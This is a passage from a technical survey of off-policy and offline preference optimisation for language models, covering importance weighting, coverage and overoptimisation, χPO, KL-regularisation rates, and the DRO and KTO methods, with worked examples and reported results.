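| Propensities wrong | 0.0669 | 0.0214 | 0.0134 | 0.0084 |
| Both wrong | 0.2652 | 0.0693 | 0.0433 | 0.0460 |

The second row does not fit the theory well. With the right propensities, the error should keep shrinking towards zero, but it levels off near 0.0166, which corresponds to a typical miss of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. A likely reason is that Xu and colleagues clipped the weights at 100 in this study, which biases the correction. The propensities were exact and the texts were film reviews, so conditions were easier for weighting than they would be on a public dataset.

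For training, they used one dataset of Reddit posts to summarise and another of conversations with an assistant, with models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini judged the results. On summaries, where the reference policy was known to be a poor match for the data, DRPO clearly beat PPO and DPO. Its win rates against seven other methods were:

| Rival | DRPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| ORPO | 57.5% |
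| cDPO | 63.5% |
| rDPO | 65.0% |
| RSO | 69.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% |
| CPO | 90.0% |
| IPO | 98.5% |

DPO and its variants mostly ran with default settings, and DRPO's 98.5% win rate over IPO suggests that those settings suited IPO badly. Unlike DPO, DRPO also generates two or three new responses to each prompt during training and scores them with the preference model. Its advantage over DPO therefore combines the effect of the weights with that of the new responses.

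PPO also uses fresh samples, so it is a fairer comparison. On the conversations, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model beat PPO 57% of the time and only matched DPO. With a more general preference model that allows circular preferences, DRPO did best on held-out conversations. On a broader set of instructions, it performed about as well as the DPO variants designed to tolerate mislabelled pairs.

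### Can the weights be bounded?

The theory behind DRPO assumes that π/μ stays below some constant for every policy in the class. Such a constant exists for any finite set of texts, but it may be enormous, because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens.

The KL penalty only loosely limits the weights of the best policy. The total preference lies between 0 and 1, so the closed-form solution allows weights up to exp(1/β), whatever the length of the text. Xu and colleagues set β to 0.04, which allows weights up to 7 × 10¹⁰. A guarantee with a constant that large is too loose to be useful, even for datasets of millions of pairs. The limit also applies only to the exact solution, and only if π_ref produced the data.

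In practice, DRPO clips the weight of each response to between 0.04 and 2.5. For a summary of 128 tokens, the maximum length, the weight reaches the upper limit when the policy gives each token on average 0.7% more probability than the reference does, and the lower limit when it gives 2.5% less. Beyond those points, the correction no longer reflects how far the policy has moved, so if the preference model is wrong, even exact propensities cannot remove the bias.

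The clipped correction may still be useful, because it raises the probability of a recorded response that did better than the preference model predicted and lowers that of one that did worse. The algorithm multiplies the clipped weight by the gradient of log π(y | x), so the weight's lower limit keeps unlikely responses from losing all their influence, a problem with objectives based on π(y | x) itself. In practice, DRPO is therefore a direct method with a small adjustment from the recorded choices. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that high variance may still be a problem when the trained policy is far from the reference.

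### Evaluating a model from logged rankings

Some datasets contain rankings of several responses. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such rankings can be used to estimate how people would judge a different model. In its set-up, the logging policy picks an ordered list of K responses from L candidates, and a person reorders the list. A policy's value is the probability that the response it puts first is the person's favourite.

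The direct, weighted and doubly robust estimators have been adapted to ranked lists of responses. The reward model is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. Plain weighting divides the new policy's probability of the whole ordered list by the old policy's, and these probabilities shrink quickly as lists grow. Seven candidates, for example, can be ordered in 5,040 ways.

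Their improvement uses the fact that a person's favourite depends on which responses are in the list but not on the order in which the policy put them. It is therefore enough to weight by the probability of the set S of responses:

V̂_set = (1/n) Σᵢ ( ν(Sᵢ) / ν₀(Sᵢ) ) × π(favouriteᵢ | Sᵢ),

where ν and ν₀ are the new and old policies' probabilities of producing that set in any order, and π(favouriteᵢ | Sᵢ) is the new policy's probability of putting the favourite first. If every list contains all seven candidates, there is only one possible set and every weight is 1.

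In simulations with an accurate reward model, a doubly robust version of the set estimator had the lowest error. When Bhargava and colleagues made the reward model inaccurate, the direct method did worse than the weighted ones, and the doubly robust estimators were less affected.

They also took 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven responses from well-known language models. They treated Phi-3 as the logging policy and evaluated mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3. Plain weighting was the least accurate method for lists of every length. The set-based weighted estimator was the most accurate for lists of more than two responses. With pairs, the direct method did well because people were nearly evenly split between the top two responses, so a constant guess of 0.5 was hard to improve on and weights only added noise.

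This test avoids the main difficulty with text. Each model had to choose among seven given responses, and the probabilities were rescaled to add up to 1 over those seven, so the weights never used the probability of a response among all possible texts. A developer whose new model writes its own answers would still face this difficulty.

Bhargava and colleagues also trained policies to maximise their estimates in three small simulated problems. DPO was among the best methods in all three, and the doubly robust set estimator came second. Better evaluation did not lead to better training here, although each result came from a single run.

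### Reweighting the reward model

Importance weights can also correct the reward model, which becomes less accurate as PPO training moves the policy away from the responses that people judged. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pause training at intervals and refit the reward model to the original pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by

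π(y_w | x) π(y_l | x) / ( μ(y_w | x) μ(y_l | x) ).

Pairs that the current policy might have generated then get more weight, and the method needs no new labels. As in Gopalan and colleagues' example, the weighting matters because the reward model cannot fit every pair. With enough data, a reward model that could represent the true rewards exactly would not need weighting.

The table shows how often each method's responses beat reference responses. A larger reward model, rather than human raters, labelled the pairs and judged the results. Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) is an earlier method that multiplies the DPO loss by the current policy's probability of the responses. Ackermann and colleagues show that this corrects for how the responses were sampled only if they were sampled uniformly.

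| | DPO | WPO | PPO or GRPO | Reweighted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The weights may have contributed little to the gain. The weight of a pair is the product of two whole-response weights, and the error bound for the refitted model grows in proportion to the largest one. To reduce the variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 in the language experiments, so a pair with a weight of 400 million counted only 1.02 times as much as a pair with a weight of 1.

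After each refit, the method also measures the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one, which lets the model move further. In single runs on summaries, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and moving the penalty's reference point without refitting the reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. In the main experiment, results for the full method varied by about 2 to 3 percentage points between runs. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but not as much as the full method.

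*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model during PPO without importance weights. It uses the labelled pairs and unlabelled responses from the current policy, and the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model. Such a method does not need the probability with which the old model wrote each response, which the approach of Ackermann and colleagues requires for every pair. That requirement makes their approach hard to use on datasets that pool responses from several models.

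## Coverage, overoptimisation and how much data is needed

Overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising the policy's score under the learned reward while its true quality falls. This happens because training moves the policy towards responses with high learned reward, including those whose reward is overestimated.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues treat overoptimisation as a failure of coverage and distinguish it from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples from the same source as its training data. Overoptimisation involves responses that the source rarely or never produced, so the data contain little or no evidence of how good they are. No algorithm can fill that gap, but one can account for it by favouring responses that people have judged.

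### How one misjudged response takes over

Suppose the reference model writes a certain bad response with probability 0.0001. A dataset of 1,000 preference pairs holds 2,000 responses, so the bad response has an 82% chance of never appearing. Its true reward is −1, but the reward model predicts 1. The reward model correctly predicts a reward of 0 for every other response.

The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.1 and a predicted reward of 1, the multiplier is exp(10), or about 22,000. The bad response's weight therefore grows from 0.0001 to 2.2, while all the other responses together have a weight of about 1. The trained model gives the bad response 69% of the time, so its average predicted reward is 0.69 and its average true reward is −0.69.

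The KL penalty was applied throughout. This policy's KL divergence from the reference is 5.7, which gives a penalty of 0.57, less than the illusory gain of 0.69. The penalty is this small because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, and even a 6,900-fold increase in probability has a logarithm of only 8.8.

The chi-squared divergence grows much faster, because it squares the ratio instead of taking its logarithm:

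χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ E[ (π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) − 1)² ], with y drawn from π_ref.

For the same policy, this divergence is about 2,400, so the penalty at β = 0.1 would be about 240. If training penalises both divergences with strength β, and the estimated rewards span a range of 1, no response can become more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as it was before training. With β = 0.1, the limit is an 11-fold increase, to about 0.1%.

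| β | Bad response, KL penalty | Bad response, chi-squared and KL penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.09% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 0.18% |

Halving β roughly doubles the bad response's probability under the combined penalty. Under the KL penalty alone, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 is enough to give the bad response most of the probability.

### Measuring coverage

Huang and colleagues measure how well the reference model's responses cover a policy by averaging π/π_ref over the policy's own responses:

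C_χ(π) = E[ π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ], with y drawn from π.

This equals 1 + 2χ²(π ‖ π_ref). It differs from the coverage ratio C(π) used earlier for bandit logs, which averages 1/μ under π. The two are equal for a policy that always takes the same action, so "always B" in the running example scores 10 on both. They differ for policies that choose at random. A copy of the logging policy, for example, scores 1 on the new measure and 2 on the old one. For a language model, a copy of the reference still scores 1 on the new measure, but its score on the old one is the number of possible responses, so the old measure is unsuitable for text.

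C_χ(π) is also the mean squared importance weight, so n records from the reference are worth roughly n/C_χ(π) fresh responses from π. It limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses. Its average error on π's responses is then

E_π[ |error| ] = E_ref[ (π/π_ref) × |error| ] ≤ √( E_ref[ (π/π_ref)² ] × E_ref[ error² ] ) = ε √C_χ(π).

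In the example above, the reward model is wrong by 2 on one response in 10,000, so ε is only 0.02. The policy that gives the bad response 69% of the time has a coefficient of about 4,700, whose square root is about 69. Multiplying 0.02 by 69 gives 1.38, which equals the gap between the predicted reward of 0.69 and the true reward of −0.69.

A method that optimises the reward model's predictions without adjustment could select any policy in its class, so it needs all-policy coverage, meaning that its guarantee depends on the largest coverage coefficient in the class. Pessimistic methods need only single-policy coverage, by the earlier argument about margins.

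### Pessimism with linear rewards

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows how to apply pessimism to comparisons when the reward is a linear function of known features, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). For a language model, the features could be the values the network computes just before its last layer.

The method first fits θ̂ to the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. A comparison is informative only about features on which the two responses differ, so the method records how much the features differed across the dataset in a matrix Σ, the average of (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ. It then scores each policy by

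V̂(π) = θ̂ · (φ̄(π) − v) − b √( (φ̄(π) − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ̄(π) − v) ),

where φ̄(π) is the average feature vector of the policy's responses. The margin's multiplier b shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features. The square root is large when a policy relies on features that rarely differed between compared responses.

The fixed vector v is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If every response shares a feature, comparisons cannot measure its effect on reward, and without v the margin could grow indefinitely. Subtracting v from every response's features removes the shared part without changing how the responses rank. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

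The regret of the policy with the highest score is at most a constant times the comparator's margin, and in the worst case no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues also construct a four-action problem in which taking the action with the highest fitted reward has an average regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n. The pessimistic policy's regret in the same problem shrinks as 1/√n.

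More data may not help if the extra comparisons involve the wrong actions. Suppose 999 comparisons are between actions A and B, and one is between A and a third action, C. If C wins by luck, the best fit gives C the highest reward the model allows. Another thousand comparisons of A with B will not correct this.

InstructGPT's labellers ranked several responses at once, and its developers split each ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting the Plackett–Luce model to whole rankings instead gives more precise estimates from the same labels once the dataset is large.

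The pessimistic score is hard to compute for a neural network, because the set of plausible rewards no longer has a simple shape. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT can substitute for this score, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. Huang and colleagues dispute this suggestion.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Their alternative, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), starts from the combined penalty and follows the same route as DPO. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another must not change the objective. This gives

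r(x, y) = β h( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) + Z(x), with h(z) = z + log z.

The link function h is the derivative of the combined penalty. Its z comes from the chi-squared part and its log z from the KL part. The term Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO, and the loss for one pair is

−log σ( clip[ β h( π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β h( π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] ),

where clip limits the difference to between −2R and 2R, and R is the largest possible reward. Apart from the clipping, replacing h with the logarithm gives DPO.

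The chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula for the reward fails. The logarithm in the KL part prevents this, and the guarantee holds even if the KL part has a much smaller weight than the chi-squared part.

In the earlier DPO example, training made the preferred response 7.4 times as likely as under π_ref and the rejected one 0.018 times as likely, so DPO's implicit rewards differed by 0.6. Under χPO with the same β, the difference is 0.1 × (9.4 + 4.0) = 1.34, which raises the predicted probability of the rater's choice from 65% to 79%. A moderate increase in a response's probability already implies a large reward under χPO, so training has less effect in pushing that probability higher.

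Huang and colleagues prove that χPO needs only single-policy coverage. If β suits the comparator π′, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most of order

R e^(2R) √( C_χ(π′) log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

The proof uses the error bound from the previous section. The reward model may overestimate the learned policy's reward by up to ε √C_χ(π̂), but the penalty subtracts roughly β C_χ(π̂)/2. The overestimate can therefore exceed the penalty by at most ε²/(2β), however large the coefficient C_χ(π̂) is. The KL penalty provides no such limit, because a policy can have a small KL divergence and a very large coefficient.

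The best β depends on the comparator's coverage, which the developer may not know. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n works for all comparators at once, but the bound then contains C_χ(π′) instead of its square root. The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When rewards are far apart, raters almost always agree, so their choices give little information about the size of the difference. The factor is 7.4 when R = 1 and about 22,000 when R = 5.

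The guarantee requires that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the best policy under the combined penalty, in addition to the earlier assumption that π_ref generated the responses.

### A test on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with a billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won, averaged over three training runs.

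| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The first row uses a standard setting for DPO, and the difference between the methods there is within the margin of error. χPO does better when the penalty is weak or training is long, which is when overoptimisation should be worst. A developer who can check quality during training and stop DPO early would gain little from χPO here. χPO would be much safer for a developer who cannot check, although its results also worsened after four passes at β = 0.05.

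The same β gives a stricter penalty in χPO than in DPO, and χPO's models stayed closer to the reference model. The comparison therefore does not show how DPO would perform with a larger β chosen to match χPO.

The strictness is a drawback for long texts. With β = 0.05 and rewards that span a range of 1, the best policy makes no response more than 21 times as likely as before. This allows an average increase of at most 2.4% per token for a summary of 128 tokens, and 0.6% for a response of 500 tokens. The KL penalty would allow up to 17% and 4% respectively. A limit on how much the probability of a whole response can increase becomes tighter per token as responses get longer, whether or not longer responses are harder to judge.

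### Adding a supervised term to DPO

A rival proposal keeps the DPO loss and adds ordinary supervised fine-tuning on responses from the reference model. Huang and colleagues attribute it to three papers from 2024, by Liu, Cen and Fisch with their respective co-authors. Training minimises

DPO loss − α β E[ log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from π_ref,

where α sets the strength of the supervised term. This discourages the model from abandoning responses that the reference often gives.

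The proposal comes from a pessimistic game. For each policy, an adversary picks the reward function that makes the policy look worst while still fitting the recorded preferences reasonably well. The learner then picks the policy that does best against this adversary. Solving this game directly is impractical for a language model, so the derivation reverses the order. The adversary picks a reward function first, and the learner responds with the best policy for it. That policy has a closed form, which leads to the simple loss above.

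Reversing the order is harmless if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in the class is also in the class. Linear reward models satisfy this condition, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not. Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail when the class is not convex.

A simplified version of their counterexample has one prompt and four responses. With 1,000 preference pairs, the reference policy gives a safe response half the time, two rare responses 0.05% of the time each, and a worthless response otherwise. The safe response has a reward of 0.5. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0. The class contains two reward functions, which differ only in which rare response gets the reward of 1. If neither rare response appears in the data, both functions fit the data equally well and the learner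 may pick the wrong one. The supervised term is also the same for both functions, so it does not help.

With β = 0.05, both DPO and the version with the supervised term give the rare bad response 96% of the time, and their regret against the safe response is 0.48. Every response in the data has become less likely than before. With the same wrong reward function, χPO gives the bad response about 0.5% of the time and has a regret of 0.003.

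A convex class would also contain the average of the two functions, which gives each rare response a value of 0.5. The adversary would choose this average, so the learner would have no reason to prefer either rare response to the safe one.

Raising β does not solve the problem. In Huang and colleagues' full counterexample, which has two prompts, a larger β keeps the policy too close to the reference policy on the other prompt. For every choice of β and α, there is at least a 6% chance that the regret exceeds a constant divided by log n. Halving regret that shrinks as 1/log n can require squaring the number of pairs, whereas halving regret that shrinks as 1/√n requires four times as many.

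The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it is weak evidence about practice because it depends on a class of only two reward functions and on the learner breaking a tie the wrong way. The experiment on summaries did not include DPO with a supervised term, so it does not show which method works better on real text.

### When preferences do not come from rewards

All these guarantees assume that each response has a reward. If preferences can be cyclic, there may be no single best response, and a common goal is to find a minimax winner, a policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough to find one. They construct two problems in which the data cover a minimax winner well, yet every algorithm has a substantial error on at least one of them, however large the dataset.

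In one example, the data contain only responses A and B, in equal numbers, and raters prefer each to the other half the time. A third response, C, never appears. In one possible world, A beats C in 75% of comparisons and C always beats B, so A is the minimax winner. In the other, A and B swap roles, so B is the winner. The data look the same in both worlds. A policy that chooses A and B equally often would lose to C 62.5% of the time in either world. The best compromise gives all three responses equal probability, and in each world some response beats it 58% of the time.

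With rewards, the learner only needs to know that a response is good, but with general preferences it must also know that no other response beats it, which requires data about those other responses. Huang and colleagues also give an iterative version of χPO, which trains against its own earlier policies. This version works if, for any policy, the data cover some policy that is nearly the best against it.

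### Why the penalised objective is easier to learn

Another group of results seems to contradict the claim that the KL penalty is too weak. These results concern how far a policy π̂ falls short on the penalised objective, J(π*) − J(π̂), where J is the true reward minus the KL penalty and π* is the policy that maximises J. With enough data, this shortfall shrinks as 1/n, while the regret bounds above shrink as 1/√n. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth then takes ten times as many records instead of a hundred times as many.

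The reason is that the penalty makes the objective curved. Near the maximum, a small change in the policy lowers the objective only slightly, and halving the change cuts the drop to about a quarter. In the running example with β = 0.1, the best policy picks B 45% of the time. If the estimated difference between the rewards is 0.05 too high, the learned policy picks B 58% of the time and its penalised objective is 0.0031 below the maximum. With an error of 0.025, the shortfall is 0.0008. Halving the error takes about four times as many records, so the shortfall is proportional to 1/n.

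Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, first proved this fast rate for the KL-penalised bandit problem, assuming that the reference policy covers every action well. They also proved that, ignoring the complexity of the reward class, any method needs at least about 1/(βε) or 1/ε² records, whichever is smaller, to guarantee a result within ε of the best value of the penalised objective.

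In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) reduced the requirement to single-policy coverage. Their method subtracts a margin from the estimated rewards and then applies the usual formula for the best KL-penalised policy. The shortfall is at most 1/β times the squared error in the rewards, averaged under a policy somewhere between the learned one and the best one. That intermediate policy could favour poorly covered actions. But if the reward estimates are never too high, this average is no larger than the average under the best policy, so only the best policy needs coverage. The fast rate with single-policy coverage therefore depends on both the margin and the KL penalty.

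Zhao and colleagues also show that under stronger penalties, such as the chi-squared divergence, the fast rate requires neither a margin nor a coverage condition. The shortfall then depends on the reward model's error under the reference policy, whose actions the data cover. In simulations with two actions, worse coverage increased the shortfall under the KL penalty but made no difference under the chi-squared penalty. On images of handwritten digits, changing the reference policy had a considerable effect under KL until the log was large, while the effect under chi-squared disappeared quickly as the log grew.

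Part of this advantage comes from aiming for a policy that takes fewer records to learn but also earns less reward. In the running example with β = 0.1, the best policy under the chi-squared penalty alone picks B 28% of the time, compared with 45% under KL.

### When the fast rate begins

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, worked out when each rate applies for finite sets of contexts and actions. Let S be the number of contexts, A the number of actions and C the largest value of π*/π_ref. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall of the pessimistic method is

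SAC/(βn) if β is larger than √(SAC/n), and √(SAC/n) if β is smaller.

No method can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. The fast rate therefore begins once n reaches about SAC/β². In the running example with β = 0.1, π* makes B 4.5 times as likely as before, so the threshold is around 900 records. With β = 0.05, it is around 7,000. With fewer records, the penalty is too weak to help, and the problem behaves like an ordinary bandit.

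The number of actions matters even when the penalty is weak, because the best penalised policy spreads its probability over all actions that tie for the highest reward. Suppose 10 of 30 actions tie and the reference policy picks uniformly from all 30. As β approaches zero, π* still picks all ten, each with only three times its reference probability. C can therefore be small even when the learner has to estimate the rewards of many actions.

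### Reversing the KL divergence

Some methods penalise the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), instead of KL(π ‖ π_ref). This penalty is equivalent to the supervised term in the alternative to χPO, since minimising it means maximising the average of log π(y | x) over the reference's responses. In *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove that pessimism also gives a fast rate with the forward penalty. As with the usual KL, the slower rate applies when the penalty is weak.

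The best policy under this penalty is

π*(y | x) = β π_ref(y | x) / (λ − r(x, y)),

where λ is a number above the largest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example of the misjudged response, with β = 0.1, this formula gives the bad response 90%, even more than the 69% under the usual KL. The forward penalty mainly stops the model from abandoning the reference's responses altogether. Cutting all of them to a tenth of their former probability costs only 0.23.

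For finite contexts and actions, the method of Zhao and colleagues avoids this result by giving any action missing from the log an estimated reward of zero, so the unseen bad response looks no better than the others and stays rare. The number of records their guarantee requires grows with the square of C, but their lower bound does not depend on C, so the true effect of coverage is still unknown. The usual KL penalty keeps C at or below exp(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The forward penalty has no such limit, and a rare response with a high reward can make C very large.

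### Learning without pessimism

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the usual KL penalty gives a fast rate even without a margin. They use the usual two-stage method, with no correction to the fitted reward model. They prove a similar result for general preferences, where the goal is the equilibrium of a game in which each player is subject to the KL penalty.

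The argument relies on the fact that no candidate policy can make a response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every candidate to some extent, so all-policy coverage holds automatically.

The price is in the constant. Under the Bradley–Terry model, and with data that match the reference, the guarantee requires

n ≥ (6/β) exp(2/β + 1) × log(N/δ)/ε

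pairs, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The part before the multiplication sign is about 120 when β = 1, 8 × 10¹⁰ when β = 0.1 and 8 × 10¹⁹ when β = 0.05. For general preferences, the corresponding number at β = 0.1 is about 2 × 10³⁹.

Wu and colleagues found in experiments that the greedy method did nearly as well as methods that deliberately explore uncertain actions. They used six actions, a learner that collected new data as it went, and β = 1. At that value the policy hardly moves, as the running example showed. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the greedy method would do on a fixed dataset or with the much smaller values of β common in fine-tuning.

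### Which measure matters

The claims that KL is too weak and that KL gives fast rates are both correct, because they use different performance measures and different comparison policies. Huang and colleagues measure true reward and compare the learned policy with any well-covered policy. The fast-rate results bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy on the penalised objective.

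In the running example, the estimation error made the policy pick B 58% of the time instead of 45%. This lowered the penalised objective by 0.0031 but raised the true reward by 0.025, because B is the better action.

The change of measure does not eliminate overoptimisation. The policy that gave the bad response 69% of the time has a true reward of −0.69 and a KL cost of 0.57, so its penalised objective is −1.26, when about 0 was possible. The fast rate without pessimism applies only once there is enough data to prevent such mistakes. With β = 0.1, a misjudged response can dominate the policy even if its reference probability is about 1 in 22,000, so the data must be informative about responses that rare. With β = 0.05, the figure is about 1 in 485 million. This requirement is the source of the factor exp(1/β), and a preference dataset of ordinary size is far too small to meet it.

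A result about the penalised objective does imply something about true reward:

V(π′) − V(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − J(π̂) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

For "always B" with β = 0.1, the last term is 0.23, which is more than the largest possible regret of 0.20. Lowering β to 0.01 cuts it to 0.023, but the fast rate would then begin only at around 200,000 records, by Ji and colleagues' estimate. A developer has to lower β as the dataset grows to keep improving the guarantee on true reward, and doing so removes the advantage of the fast rate.

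The choice of measure depends on why the developer uses the penalty. The developer may want to keep abilities or a style of the reference model that the reward does not capture, even if this lowers the reward. The penalised objective is then the real goal, and the fast rates are relevant if β is large and the data are plentiful. More often, the penalty is a precaution against errors in the reward model, and the developer judges the fine-tuned model by how often people prefer its responses. If the developer would drop the penalty given a perfect reward model, true reward is the right measure, and coverage limits what a fixed dataset can achieve.

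## Learning from users' ratings and reactions

Users of a deployed chatbot can rate a single response with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and these ratings are cheaper to collect than preference pairs. The resulting data is close to a classical bandit log, and a developer who still has the old model can often compute each response's propensity. But the log contains no second response to the same prompt, and most users never rate anything.

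### Direct reward optimisation

DPO relies on the fact that a response's reward equals β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + V*(x), where π* is the best KL-penalised policy and V*(x) = β log Z(x). Comparing two responses cancels V*(x), but a single rating leaves it in place. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, therefore train a second network, V, to estimate it. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), came mainly from Google DeepMind. It minimises

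½ E[ ( r(x, y) − V(x) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) )² ]

over the logged responses. In bandit terms this is a direct method, because V plus the log-ratio serves as a reward model. The loss contains no propensities. Richemond and colleagues prove that if the logging policy and π_ref can produce the same responses, π* and V* are its only exact solution.

In the running example, a success becomes a thumbs-up worth 1 and a failure becomes a thumbs-down worth 0. With β = 0.1 and enough records, DRO fits rewards of 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, gives B a probability of 45% and sets V to 0.55. Individual ratings are noisy, but minimizing the squared error fits their average. DRIFT, which puts each rating through an exponential, gave B a probability of only 13% on the same kind of data.

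Up to a constant factor, one record moves the policy in the direction

( r − V(x) ) ∇ log π(y | x) − (β/2) ∇ ( log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) )².

The first term raises the probability of responses rated above V(x) and lowers the probability of those rated below it. The second term moves the policy back towards the reference.

When a model trains on its own fresh responses, subtracting a baseline only reduces noise, because ∇ log π averages to zero over those responses. That average is generally not zero over logged responses, so a wrong baseline V changes the result. In the running example, fixing V at 0 makes every response look better than expected. Training then favours the most common responses in the log, and B ends up with 13%, compared with 35% when V is fixed at the average rating of 0.52.

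### Kahneman–Tversky optimisation

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, started from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and they become less sensitive as they move away from it. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) applies this idea to the log-ratio q = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). The loss for one record is

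λ_D ( 1 − σ( β(q − z₀) ) ) if the user liked the response,

λ_U ( 1 − σ( β(z₀ − q) ) ) if the user disliked it.

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of π from π_ref, and the analyst sets the weights λ_D and λ_U. The logistic function σ replaces Kahneman and Tversky's original formula, which made training numerically unstable.

Sampling from the model to estimate z₀ would be slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, averages the log-ratios for these pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased.

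Differentiating the loss shows what z₀ does. A liked response pushes log π(y | x) up, and a disliked one pushes it down, with a strength of

λ β σ( β(q − z₀) ) ( 1 − σ( β(q − z₀) ) ).

The push is strongest when q equals z₀ and weakens as q moves away from z₀ in either direction. KTO therefore learns little from records that the model already fits very well or very badly. This helps if a badly fitted record is mislabelled, but it hurts if the record is correct and difficult.

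Unlike V in DRO, z₀ is not subtracted from the rating, so a thumbs-up always pushes a response's probability up, even if users give most responses to that prompt a thumbs-up. If users like a response with probability p, the net push is proportional to λ_D p − λ_U (1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U), or one half if the weights are equal.

In the running example, A is at this threshold, so the upward and downward pushes on its probability cancel, and B's probability rises until the policy always picks it. Now suppose users become more generous, liking A 60% of the time and B 80%. Training then pushes both probabilities up, and A appears nine times as often in the log. With β = 0.1, B's probability settles at about 25%. DRO would still give B 45%, because V rises to offset the higher ratings.

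Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that λ_D times the number of liked examples is 1 to 1.5 times λ_U times the number of disliked ones. At a ratio of 1, the threshold equals the overall share of liked responses, so the weights act as a baseline, but one that is the same for every prompt. If users like 90% of jokes and 30% of answers about tax, and the log has equal numbers of each, the threshold is 60%. KTO would then raise the probability of a below-average joke that 80% of users like and lower that of an excellent tax answer that 50% like.

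KTO did well in its first tests, which used public research datasets. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one liked and one disliked response, then used KTO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The model solved 53.5% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 40.0% after DPO. With only one response from each pair, KTO reached 50.0%. Removing z₀ when training used both responses lowered the score to 49.5%. KTO and DPO scored within a point of each other on tests of general knowledge and programming.

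KTO also worked with unbalanced data. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the liked responses and raised λ_D to compensate, KTO still beat DPO on another 7-billion-parameter model. *MR-Align* (2025) later used KTO to train reasoning models to give factually accurate answers.

### DRO against KTO

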